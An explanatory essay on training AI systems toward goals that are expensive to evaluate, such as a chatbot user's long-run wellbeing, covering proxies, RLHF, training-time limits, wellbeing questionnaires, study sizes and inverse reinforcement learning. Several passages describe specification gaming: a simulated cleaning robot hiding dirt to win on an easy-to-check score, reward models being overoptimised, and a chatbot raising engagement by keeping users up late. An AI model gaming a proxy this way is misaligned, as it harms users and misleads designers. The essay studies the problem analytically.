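# Expensive objective functions: training AI on goals that are costly to check, such as a user's long-run wellbeing

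## What makes an objective expensive

An expensive objective function is a goal that people can evaluate only slowly, rarely or at great cost. Such goals are a problem for AI designers, who train systems by trial and feedback, because training needs far more feedback than evaluating these goals can supply. Designers therefore train on signals that are easier to obtain, which may or may not track progress toward the goal.

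The standard example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that its goal could be the user's happiness with the work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training attempt, so the designer uses quicker checks, namely whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Those checks don't show whether the robot was right to throw something away. It should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone. The sure way to tell rubbish from lost property is to ask the people who work there, but they will tolerate only a limited number of questions.

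*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small simulation of such a robot to compare two hand-written programs on 20 random floor plans. One program conceals any dirt it stands on, while the other carries dirt to the bin. The concealing program gets 24.0 on the easy-to-check score and the other gets 23.9, but their true scores are 0.0 and 3.6. The gap between the two measures is there by design, so the result isn't evidence of how often such gaps occur in practice. But a training process with access only to the easy-to-check score would have no basis for favoring the program that carries dirt to the bin.

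The user's verdict after hours of inspection is the *true objective*, the outcome that the designer or user cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it in time. The user's first reaction is a *proxy*, an easier-to-obtain signal that stands in for the true objective. A *query* is one evaluation of the true objective, such as one afternoon of careful inspection or, for a chatbot, one follow-up interview with a user six months later. The *query cost* is whatever a query takes in money, labour, delay, privacy or risk to the person. The *horizon* is the time between an action and the outcome used to judge it. It is close to zero for a swept floor, where the cost is the inspector's hours, but may be a year for a user's wellbeing, where most of the cost is the wait.

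The problem can now be written down. Let π be the policy, meaning the rule by which the system chooses what to do. Let x be one episode of its behaviour (an office cleaned, a user advised over some weeks) and U(x) the true value of that episode. The designer wants the π that maximises the expected value E[U(x)] over the episodes that π produces, under these conditions:

- The designer may query U at most B times, and each query costs c.
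- A query about an episode that ends at time t returns an answer only at time t + d. The answer is U(x) + ε, where ε is random noise.
- A proxy P(x) is available at once for every episode, at almost no cost.

If B is unlimited and d is zero, this is ordinary training. If the proxy P always ranked policies as the true objective U does, the designer could ignore U. For the harder cases in between, Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few calls to the true objective with many calls to an imperfect proxy. In one version, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them.

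The designer also has to construct P. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) note that a goal such as "maximize happiness" usually can't be measured directly, so the designer chooses measurable variables to stand in for it. Each variable has a cost, and the designer looks for the lowest-cost set that still covers what matters. If an outcome can't be observed during training, the paper advises measuring its causes instead. This works only if the measured causes leave out nothing important, which is a strong assumption about a person's life.

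### Two neighbouring problems

Many worries about AI start from a goal that nobody can state exactly. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward function is too complex to codify, so the system optimises an approximation. More checking does not correct a wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues made the same distinction, writing that a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, whereas an expensive objective leads to harm through bad extrapolation from a few samples.

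Other outputs are too difficult for the evaluator to judge. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. They class mistakes made in haste as tractable and this kind of failure as fundamental. Research judgements can also be too difficult to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, which human experts are likely to disagree about.

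The literature often uses "scalable oversight" for both expensive goals and outputs that evaluators can't judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both usages: making good use of limited human oversight, and supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The difficulty comes from an expensive objective, rather than an unjudgeable output, if it would disappear for an evaluator with unlimited money and instant answers about the future.

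Wellbeing only arguably passes this test. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it consists in pleasant states or in something more like flourishing, so part of the problem is one of definition, which a follow-up interview can't settle. Treating wellbeing as an expensive objective assumes that a person's considered report a year later, or some other late measurement, is good enough to serve as U.

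### How feedback trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each adjustment is called an update. The system then makes new attempts with the updated parameters, and the cycle repeats.

Some objectives cost almost nothing to score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero largely on problems with checkable answers. A rule compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and test cases checked the code it wrote. For tasks like these, designers can check the true objective millions of times, so they have little need for a proxy.

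No such rule exists for good advice, and people cannot score millions of answers by hand. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Casper and colleagues divide into three steps:

1. People look at samples of the system's output, often two at a time, and mark the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate those verdicts. Fitting it means minimising Σ ℓ(r̂(xᵢ), yᵢ), where r̂(xᵢ) is the reward model's score for sample xᵢ, yᵢ is the human verdict and ℓ measures the mismatch between them.
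3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original system to maximise the expected score E[r̂(x)], usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point.

The reward model can score any number of new outputs without asking anyone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. RLHF is still the part that handles preferences that are hard to quantify.

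When the true objective is a benefit to the user a year from now, RLHF replaces that benefit with a rater's quick preference, then replaces the rater with a reward model's prediction. DeepSeek added a third substitution in the helpfulness part of R1's training by having an earlier DeepSeek model, instead of human raters, compare the answers. The model compared each pair four times to produce 66,000 training pairs.

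### Why training cannot wait

Suppose a designer refuses all substitutes and insists on a six-month follow-up before each update. A thousand successive updates then take 500 years.

A thousand is a realistic number. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates of 512 answers each. DeepSeek generated the answers in rounds of 8,192, each enough for 16 updates, so the run needed about 650 rounds. At six months a round, that would take 325 years. A research-scale run in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of how language models learn to use tools, had 500 rounds of 1,280 attempts, which would take 250 years and require 640,000 follow-ups.

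The obvious reply is to follow many users at once. This helps up to a point. A larger batch of users averages out the noise in each update, so the system can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. But the updates still form a chain, because the behaviour that the next group of users meets depends on the last correction. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a simple relation that fits a range of tasks. In one common form it reads

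K(n) = K₀ × (1 + n₀/n)

where K(n) is the number of updates needed with n samples per update, K₀ is a floor that no batch size can beat, and n₀ is the critical batch size, at which training needs exactly twice the floor. A run that takes 1,000 updates at the critical batch size can never take fewer than 500, however many users the designer recruits. That is still 250 years. The derivation rests on what its authors call "many unfounded assumptions", though it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude on the tasks they tried.

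More recent evidence from language models shows a similar pattern. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with batches of 64 to 4,096 problems. Up to 1,024 problems, when they retuned the step size, the model learned about as much per answer as with small batches, so doubling the batch roughly halved the number of updates needed. This no longer held at 2,048 and above. Going from 64 to 1,024 problems therefore cuts the number of updates about sixteenfold, which would reduce the imaginary designer's 500 years to about 31.

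Staggering the groups has limited benefit. A designer could enrol new users every day and update the model daily on incoming reports, but each report would describe the effects of a version about 180 updates old.

The number of rounds therefore needs to be kept low, separately from the number of samples. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure called deployment efficiency, which counts how often the system that collects the data changes during training. Standard methods change it hundreds to millions of times. The paper's own method learned to control simulated robots in 5 to 10 deployments, which at six months each would take two and a half to five years. It needs so few because it learns a model of how the robot's world works and practises inside it. But it also assumes a known reward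 that a computer can calculate for any situation, and nobody can calculate the reward for wellbeing. Even in principle, the number of deployments can only be reduced so far. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for one well-studied class of decision problems, reaching a near-optimal policy takes a minimum number of deployments, even when each can collect a large batch of data.

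Designers can avoid querying the objective at every update. They collect one set of six-month outcomes, fit a reward model to it, and run all thousand updates against the model's predictions, so they wait six months only once. Like any proxy, the predictions can be overoptimised, which means that training pushes them so far that the true objective stops improving or gets worse.

### Why wellbeing is the standard example

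When the objective is a chatbot user's wellbeing, every term of the formal problem has an awkward value. The delay d is long, the noise ε is large because many other things happen to a person in a year, and B is small. P is plentiful because users rate answers, come back, and keep talking.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for language models optimised for long-term wellbeing. They accept that training on immediate preferences works well where success is visible at once, as with working code, but they worry about using it for life advice. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Answering that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable on any one evening, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each answer separately will never penalise this harm, because it comes from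 the sequence of answers, so a query has to cover the whole sequence.

Anderson and colleagues also rank possible training signals by how expensive they are. The least expensive are features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to see another person's side. Models that predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out are more expensive. The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards. Critics object that such follow-up is too noisy to train on and would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues concede that measurement is difficult, and want it to be voluntary and minimal. They add that the current alternative, optimising for engagement, also shapes people's lives over the long run, without any audit. This is a fair answer to the privacy concern, but it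 doesn't solve the problem of noise.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) identify the underlying assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time. They explain that researchers seldom check this during development because diary studies and panels that follow people for months are hard to scale up, their results are hard to attribute to any particular model behaviour, and the evidence generally arrives after developers have finished the model.

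Other fields have objectives of the same kind. In education, a teacher can see a finished exercise right away, but it takes months to find out whether the student can do the next one alone. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that relying on AI to bridge a skill gap can leave people with a false sense of competence. They also cite a year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual erosion of expertise. A one-month study could have recorded the gains and missed most of the erosion. In medicine, trying out a new policy may also harm patients, a risk that office cleaning doesn't have. Research strategy perhaps takes the longest to evaluate, because it can take a decade to learn whether a line of work was worth starting, and experts may still disagree then.

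## What it costs to measure long-run wellbeing

Anyone who wants to know how well a user will be doing in a year must first decide what counts as doing well. The three main accounts of wellbeing call for different data.

If wellbeing is how good life feels from moment to moment, researchers need reports of people's feelings, taken at the time or soon afterwards. If it is life satisfaction, they can simply ask people to judge their life as a whole. Some hold instead that wellbeing consists of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which improve a life whether or not the person is pleased with them. Researchers who favour such lists often record education, career success and material comforts, according to *Measuring Well-Being in Sport Performers*. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) gives two common objections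 to these lists, that it is hard to draw up an uncontroversial one and that people differ in how much weight they give to, say, career and family.

These accounts can disagree about whose life is going better. Suppose Anna is a well-paid lawyer who considers her life close to ideal, but she spends most of her working day tense and most evenings exhausted. Ben works part-time in a garden centre and enjoys most of his days, many of them with friends, though he wishes he had achieved more. Ben does better on felt experience and Anna on life satisfaction. Either could do better on a list of goods, depending on how its author weighs career success against friendship.

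Survey data show a similar split. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 4,000 American adults twice. People with higher incomes were clearly more satisfied with their lives, but their reports of how they felt the previous day were not consistently better. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings also varied separately, so measuring feelings alone seems to take at least two numbers. A designer who wants a single true objective U has to pick one account of wellbeing or weight several, and that choice could change the advice a chatbot learns to give Anna about a promotion.

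### How the instruments work

The Satisfaction With Life Scale consists of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 27.0 and a standard deviation of 5.2 among residents of Leipzig. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and psychologists use it as a common unit for the size of effects. In the American survey, people took about 75 seconds to complete the whole scale and 12 seconds to answer a single question about life satisfaction.

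*The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) presents a broader measure, covering the five parts of a flourishing life that PERMA stands for: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. People answer 23 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Three questions cover each part, and the other eight cover negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness. Each part gets a separate score, and Butler and Kern advise against merging these into one, because a good total can hide, for example, very poor relationships. This makes the profile awkward to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a single number.

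The engagement part has problems as a target for chatbots. In one question, people rate how often they lose track of time while doing something they enjoy, so a chatbot that kept users talking late into the night might raise their scores. Answers to the three engagement questions are also not very consistent with each other. In *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context*, Jourdan, Serrand and colleagues (2026) gave a French version to 612 adults and found an internal consistency of 0.53 for engagement, compared with 0.91 for meaning, where 1 would mean the questions all measure the same thing.

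Anderson and colleagues suggest using both these questionnaires in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. They would first use the answers to evaluate systems, and use them for training only after validation.

Experience sampling measures feelings more directly. A phone prompts people several times a day to record what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel, and the researcher averages the reports. This avoids most problems of memory. However, *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a study of older adults' conversations with a robot, notes that it may disrupt daily life, and that people who keep diaries instead may not do so consistently. Answering repeatedly can also change the answers. Lucas describes an experiment on personality in which people who rated themselves in several situations reported larger differences between situations than people who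 rated themselves in only one.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues proposed the day reconstruction method in 2004 as a less demanding alternative. The person divides the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or walking the dog, and describes where they were, who was there and how they felt during each one. The researcher can weight the episodes by their length to estimate how much of the day felt good. The person can finish in one sitting, but their answers cover only one day.

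### How far to trust the scores

Retest reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others and 0 if the first score gives no information about the second. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* cites the small German retest in the table, which used a four-question scale of recent feelings.

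| Measure | Time between tests | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | about 4 weeks | 0.79 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | 6 years | 0.66 | Hinz and colleagues |
| Single life-satisfaction question | about 4 weeks | 0.67 to 0.74 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Single life-satisfaction question | within a one-hour interview | 0.62 | Lucas |
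| Parts of the PERMA-Profiler | 2 to 12 weeks | 0.51 to 0.90 | Butler and Kern |
| Happiness yesterday | about 4 weeks | 0.57 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Anxiety yesterday | about 4 weeks | 0.45 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Feelings over the past 4 weeks | 4 to 7 weeks | 0.54 | *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* |
| Day reconstruction, one day | 4 weeks | 0.40 to 0.60 | Lucas |

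People's feelings change from day to day, so the lower figures for feelings aren't due only to poor measurement. But those daily changes are still noise to a designer who wants to know how someone's year went.

With a standard deviation of 5.2 and a reliability of 0.79, the typical error in one person's Satisfaction With Life score is 5.2 × √(1 − 0.79), or about 2.4 points. A user's score would have to change by about 6.6 points between two interviews, more than a fifth of the scale, to fall outside the range that such errors produce 95% of the time. One follow-up interview is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot helped that user, though averages over many users can still be precise.

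Critics also worry that trivial circumstances affect people's answers. In a well-known 1983 experiment, Schwarz and Clore put people in a good or bad mood and found large differences in their reported life satisfaction. Lucas reviews the later evidence, most of which is reassuring. The original mood experiments averaged only 11 people per condition and reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Nine replications, with samples five to ten times as large, found an average effect of around 0.15 standard deviations. A study of almost a million Americans found no effect of the day's weather. Question order usually matters little too, although in one large survey people reported lower satisfaction just after questions about politics. A question that turned their attention back to their own lives removed this effect.

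Even 0.15 standard deviations could mislead a chatbot company, because the lasting effect it is looking for may be even smaller. If the company put its questionnaire inside the app, right after a pleasant conversation, a passing good mood could look like a lasting benefit. Contacting users at a random time, away from the chatbot, would be safer.

No perfect measure exists to compare these scores with. Across studies, friends' and relatives' ratings of a person correlate at 0.42 with the person's own. Life satisfaction also predicts suicidal behaviour, and job satisfaction predicts who will leave their job. This is fairly good evidence that the answers contain information about people's lives, but it doesn't show which account of wellbeing is right.

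### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot leaves users better off after a year than the old one. It randomly assigns users to the two versions and compares their average wellbeing scores. Let n be the number of users in each group (or arm), σ the standard deviation of the scores, and d the true difference between the versions in units of σ. The measured difference in averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

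By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These two requirements mean that the true difference must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting dσ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300, because an effect a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many people.

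On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, 0.05 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point, which is how much the average score would rise if one user in four raised one of their five answers by a single step. At the upper end of the range, Lucas found in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) that becoming disabled lowered life satisfaction by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations. A chatbot's advice would rarely change a life that much, so it is reasonable to plan for effects well below 0.2 standard deviations. Such effects can still matter when a company has hundreds of millions of users.

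The company can reduce the required sample by also measuring everyone at the start and subtracting the part of each final score that the first score predicts. This multiplies the sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two scores. Hinz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.73 over one year. With that correlation, the company would need about 2,900 people per arm instead of 6,300.

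A more reliable questionnaire also reduces the number of people needed, because noise adds to σ and makes the same real change look smaller. If the real change is 0.05 standard deviations of error-free wellbeing, a study needs about 9,400 people per arm with a single question (reliability 0.67) and about 7,900 with the five-statement scale (0.79). The longer scale takes each person an extra minute, which is worth it to recruit about 1,500 fewer people per arm. The questionnaires are the cheapest part of the study. At 75 seconds each, 12,600 people would spend about 260 hours on the final one. Experience sampling would take far more effort, since six reports a day for two weeks from the same number of people would come to more than a million reports.

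From all this effort, the company learns only whether one version is better than another on average, not what to change next.

### What goes wrong over a year

The company can't simply shorten the wait, because people get used to changes in their lives, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), the best-known evidence for this, compared 22 lottery winners with 22 other people from the same area. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the others at 3.82, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But 29 people whom accidents had paralysed gave an average of 2.96, which suggests they had not fully adapted, and nobody had measured any of these people's happiness beforehand.

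Later studies followed more people and found that adaptation varies. The people in Lucas's disability study adapted very little over the following years. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. So the speed of adaptation depends on the event and perhaps on how wellbeing is defined. A three-month survey might detect a temporary improvement or a lasting one, and researchers can tell which only by asking again later.

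Participants also drop out between surveys. Hinz and colleagues followed up their Leipzig sample after six years and got usable answers from about half of it. Dropout can be higher even over much shorter gaps. Jourdan and colleagues had matched answers from fewer than 180 of their 612 participants after about a month, and in one of Butler and Kern's samples only 45 of 166 people answered again after two weeks. But Kapteyn and colleagues kept 93% of participants over roughly four weeks, using a standing panel whose members regularly answer surveys. If half the users drop out, the company has to enrol 12,600 people per arm to finish with 6,300.

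Enrolling more people doesn't remove the bias that arises when those who drop out differ from those who stay. In Leipzig, the people who dropped out had scored 0.20 standard deviations lower at the start than those who stayed. Researchers can adjust for a difference at the start, but they can't see how the people who left have changed since then. Suppose a chatbot leaves one user in twenty a standard deviation worse off and has no effect on the rest. Its true average effect is −0.05 standard deviations. If the harmed users are the ones who stop replying, the measured effect is zero, however large the study.

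Many other things also affect people's lives over a year. In Leipzig, people whose anxiety rose tended to become less satisfied, and people who gained social support tended to become more satisfied, with correlations of −0.30 and 0.21. Even the change in anxiety accounts for only 9% of the variation in how satisfaction changed. Random assignment balances such influences between the groups on average, so it can show that the new version caused a difference. But a user who talks to the chatbot five times a week has had about 130 conversations by a six-month interview, and one score covers all of them. To learn which kind of reply helped or harmed users, the company would have to vary one behaviour at a time, with thousands of people for each. The comparison group can also get help elsewhere. If three in ten of them get the same kind of help from another chatbot, the difference between the groups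 shrinks by 30% and the required sample doubles.

Privacy limits what the company can do about this. To compare two versions, it needs to know only which version each person used and how they scored. But to train a reward model on individual outcomes, it has to link people's answers about loneliness or sadness to their conversations, which may be just as personal. Anderson and colleagues propose making the follow-up voluntary, which lets users decide whether to share this information, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. In Leipzig, only a third of the people the researchers first invited took part.

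The last cost is one that no budget can remove. A designer can put a simulated robot back in its starting position and try something else, but nobody can give a user the same year twice. For user i, the effect of the new version is

τᵢ = Yᵢ(new) − Yᵢ(old)

where each Y is the user's wellbeing after a year with that version. The company only ever observes one of the two. With enough people it can estimate the average of τᵢ, but that average hides a good deal. An average gain of 0.05 could mean that everyone gained 0.05, or that 55% of users gained half a standard deviation and 45% lost the same amount. Letting each person try both versions in turn doesn't solve this, because the advice they followed in the first period has already changed the life they bring to the second.

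### Why people's own predictions don't remove the cost

A far cheaper method would be to ask users at the end of a conversation how satisfied they expect to be in a year. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found systematic errors in them.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent academic post. On a seven-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't, a gap of 2.5 points. Former assistant professors who had faced the decision in the previous five years reported about 5.2 and 4.7, a gap of about half a point. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people overlook how good they are at coming to terms with bad news. The study was small, however, and it compared one group's predictions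 with another group's experiences.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from the wording of the questions. When people predict how they will feel after an event, they tend to think of their feelings about that event. When researchers later ask how they feel in general, they describe their overall mood, which depends on many other things. Predictions looked much more accurate when both questions were clearly about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people also overestimate their reactions in many studies without this flaw. The dispute matters for a chatbot company whichever side is right, because the company wants to know about the user's life in general, and predictions about an event don't match later reports of general mood well.

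Predictions with the wrong numbers might still be useful if they rank people correctly. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed earlier studies to check this and found a correlation of 0.28 between what people predicted and what they later felt, which is better than guessing but accounts for only about 8% of the variation. People's predictions are consistent over short periods, but that doesn't make them accurate. Kapteyn and colleagues asked people twice, about a month apart, to place their lives five years ahead on an imaginary ladder. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.66, roughly the same as for a question about current satisfaction.

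Asking people to look back on an experience has its own problems. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having kidney stones broken up. Patients' memories of how bad the procedure was depended on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it took.

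Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to a normal procedure or to one that the doctor prolonged with a less painful ending. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as about 10% less unpleasant.

These findings have held up, with a qualification. In a meta-analysis of 174 results, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) found that the peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations of it, while duration had almost no effect. But the experience's average predicted those evaluations about as well as the peak and end. Memory may therefore be a reasonable guide to how intense an experience was but a poor guide to how long it lasted. If a user had eight bad months and then four good ones, their rating of the year at its end could differ a lot from the sum of their daily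 ratings.

If wellbeing is life satisfaction, a user's judgment at the end of the year measures it directly, even if they have forgotten much of the year. If wellbeing is felt experience, the company needs reports from throughout the year. On either account, a user's prediction at the end of a conversation is only a proxy, and the conversation itself can distort it. A chatbot that makes someone confident about a bad plan will raise their prediction just as one that helps them find a good plan will. The company would still have to follow some users for the full year to find out how wrong their predictions were.

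## Inferring lasting values from brief behaviour

Asking people about their lives takes more time and effort than recording what they do. Their behaviour may also contain information about the distant future. A student who revises every evening gives some evidence of how much she wants to pass an exam, months before anyone knows whether she will. If a designer could interpret such evidence reliably, a system could learn what its users want in the long run without waiting for the outcome.

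Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to infer what people value from how they behave. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists had already been working on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice.

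Steinhardt and Evans (2017) give a Bayesian version in their essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let R be a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. An algorithm observes a person in situations s₀ to sₙ, taking actions a₀ to aₙ. The probability of R given these observations is

P(R | s₀…sₙ, a₀…aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

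where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(R) is how plausible R was before the algorithm saw anything. The other terms come from a behavioural model, an assumption about how someone with reward R would act. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards usually counting for less. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always choose the best action when it is high.

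An algorithm's conclusions about what a user values depend on its model of her behaviour as much as on the data. Suppose she can either keep chatting at midnight or go to sleep, and the algorithm starts with even odds on which she values more. It assumes that people who prefer chatting keep going on 80% of nights and people who prefer sleep on 30%. After three nights of chatting, the odds are (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, that she prefers chatting. But if people who prefer sleep also keep going on 80% of nights, because they find it hard to stop, the odds should stay even however many nights she chats.

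IRL has worked well on some practical problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Route choice is a favourable case, though, because drivers soon find out whether a route was any good and can choose differently next time.

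Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to imitate people from using it to find out what they want. A wrong reward that produces the right behaviour is acceptable to a designer who only wants imitation, but not to one who wants to improve users' lives.

### Short records of long plans

Steinhardt and Evans worry about misspecification, where the truth lies outside the family of models being fitted. They think models of long-term plans are especially vulnerable to it, partly because companies tend to have the wrong kind of data.

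To track a plan as it unfolds, an algorithm needs panel data, which follow the same people over time. Internet services more often have something closer to repeated cross-sections, which are snapshots of different people at different times. Steinhardt and Evans compare these to election polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, suppose a chatbot company finds that 10% of its users ask for reassurance about a relationship on any given evening. The same tenth of users might be asking every night, or everyone might be asking about three times a month. The snapshots would look the same in both cases, although the first is much more worrying.

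Some companies hold years of data on individuals, but these records omit most of what happens offline, where long-term plans often produce their results. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a service might record a student reading course notes and Wikipedia on most days, but not the final exam or the internship she got because of it. An algorithm given only the reading history has to infer her purpose without data on the outcome.

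Missing information can also mislead an algorithm about what people value. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that medical records may omit things the decision-maker knew at the time, so that near-optimal decisions look like mistakes and the inferred reward is misleading. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. People can also know less than an algorithm assumes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and having to reset them. An algorithm might infer that this person likes resetting passwords.

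A longer record brings another difficulty, because people change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods for interpreting the behaviour of fallible people assume that they act in the same way over time. This assumption is a poor fit for a user who is still learning what a chatbot is good for.

Even with a complete record of someone's behaviour, an algorithm may choose the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in it can easily cancel out that advantage.

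A calculation shows how small the errors can be. The log score, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives a probability of 0.99 to the task every day, including day 100. Its score is

99 × ln(0.99) + ln(0.01) ≈ −5.60

The correct model predicts the change on day 100 but assigns each day's action a probability slightly below 1. If that probability is 0.95, the model scores 100 × ln(0.95) ≈ −5.13, which is higher than the incorrect model's score. If it is 0.94, the score falls to −6.19, which is lower than the incorrect model's, so an algorithm that selects models by their log score would select the one in which the person likes being bored.

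Short records make this worse. A 100-day period contains 91 ten-day windows, and only one includes day 100. In each of the other 90, the wrong model scores −0.10, while the correct model scores −0.51 if it gives each action a probability of 0.95. Averaged over all 91 windows, the wrong model still scores higher, at −0.15 against −0.51. To overtake it, the correct model would have to give each action a probability of about 0.985, compared with 0.946 when the algorithm is given all 100 days at once.

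The error matters as soon as circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, but the wrong model predicts that they will keep doing the boring work. An AI assistant relying on that model might not mention the shortcut. Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on getting the predictions most closely tied to the reward right, such as what happens on day 100, but this requires knowing in advance which days matter. Statisticians can avoid guessing at motives by using a surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from several early measurements, but they need to have observed the late outcome for at least some people.

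### Whether better prediction would reveal the goal

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Someone working towards a goal probably doesn't behave just like someone who enjoys the work. For example, a student preparing for an exam might skip topics that aren't on the syllabus and work harder as the date approaches. A model that understood her goal could predict these details, so it might get the better score after all.

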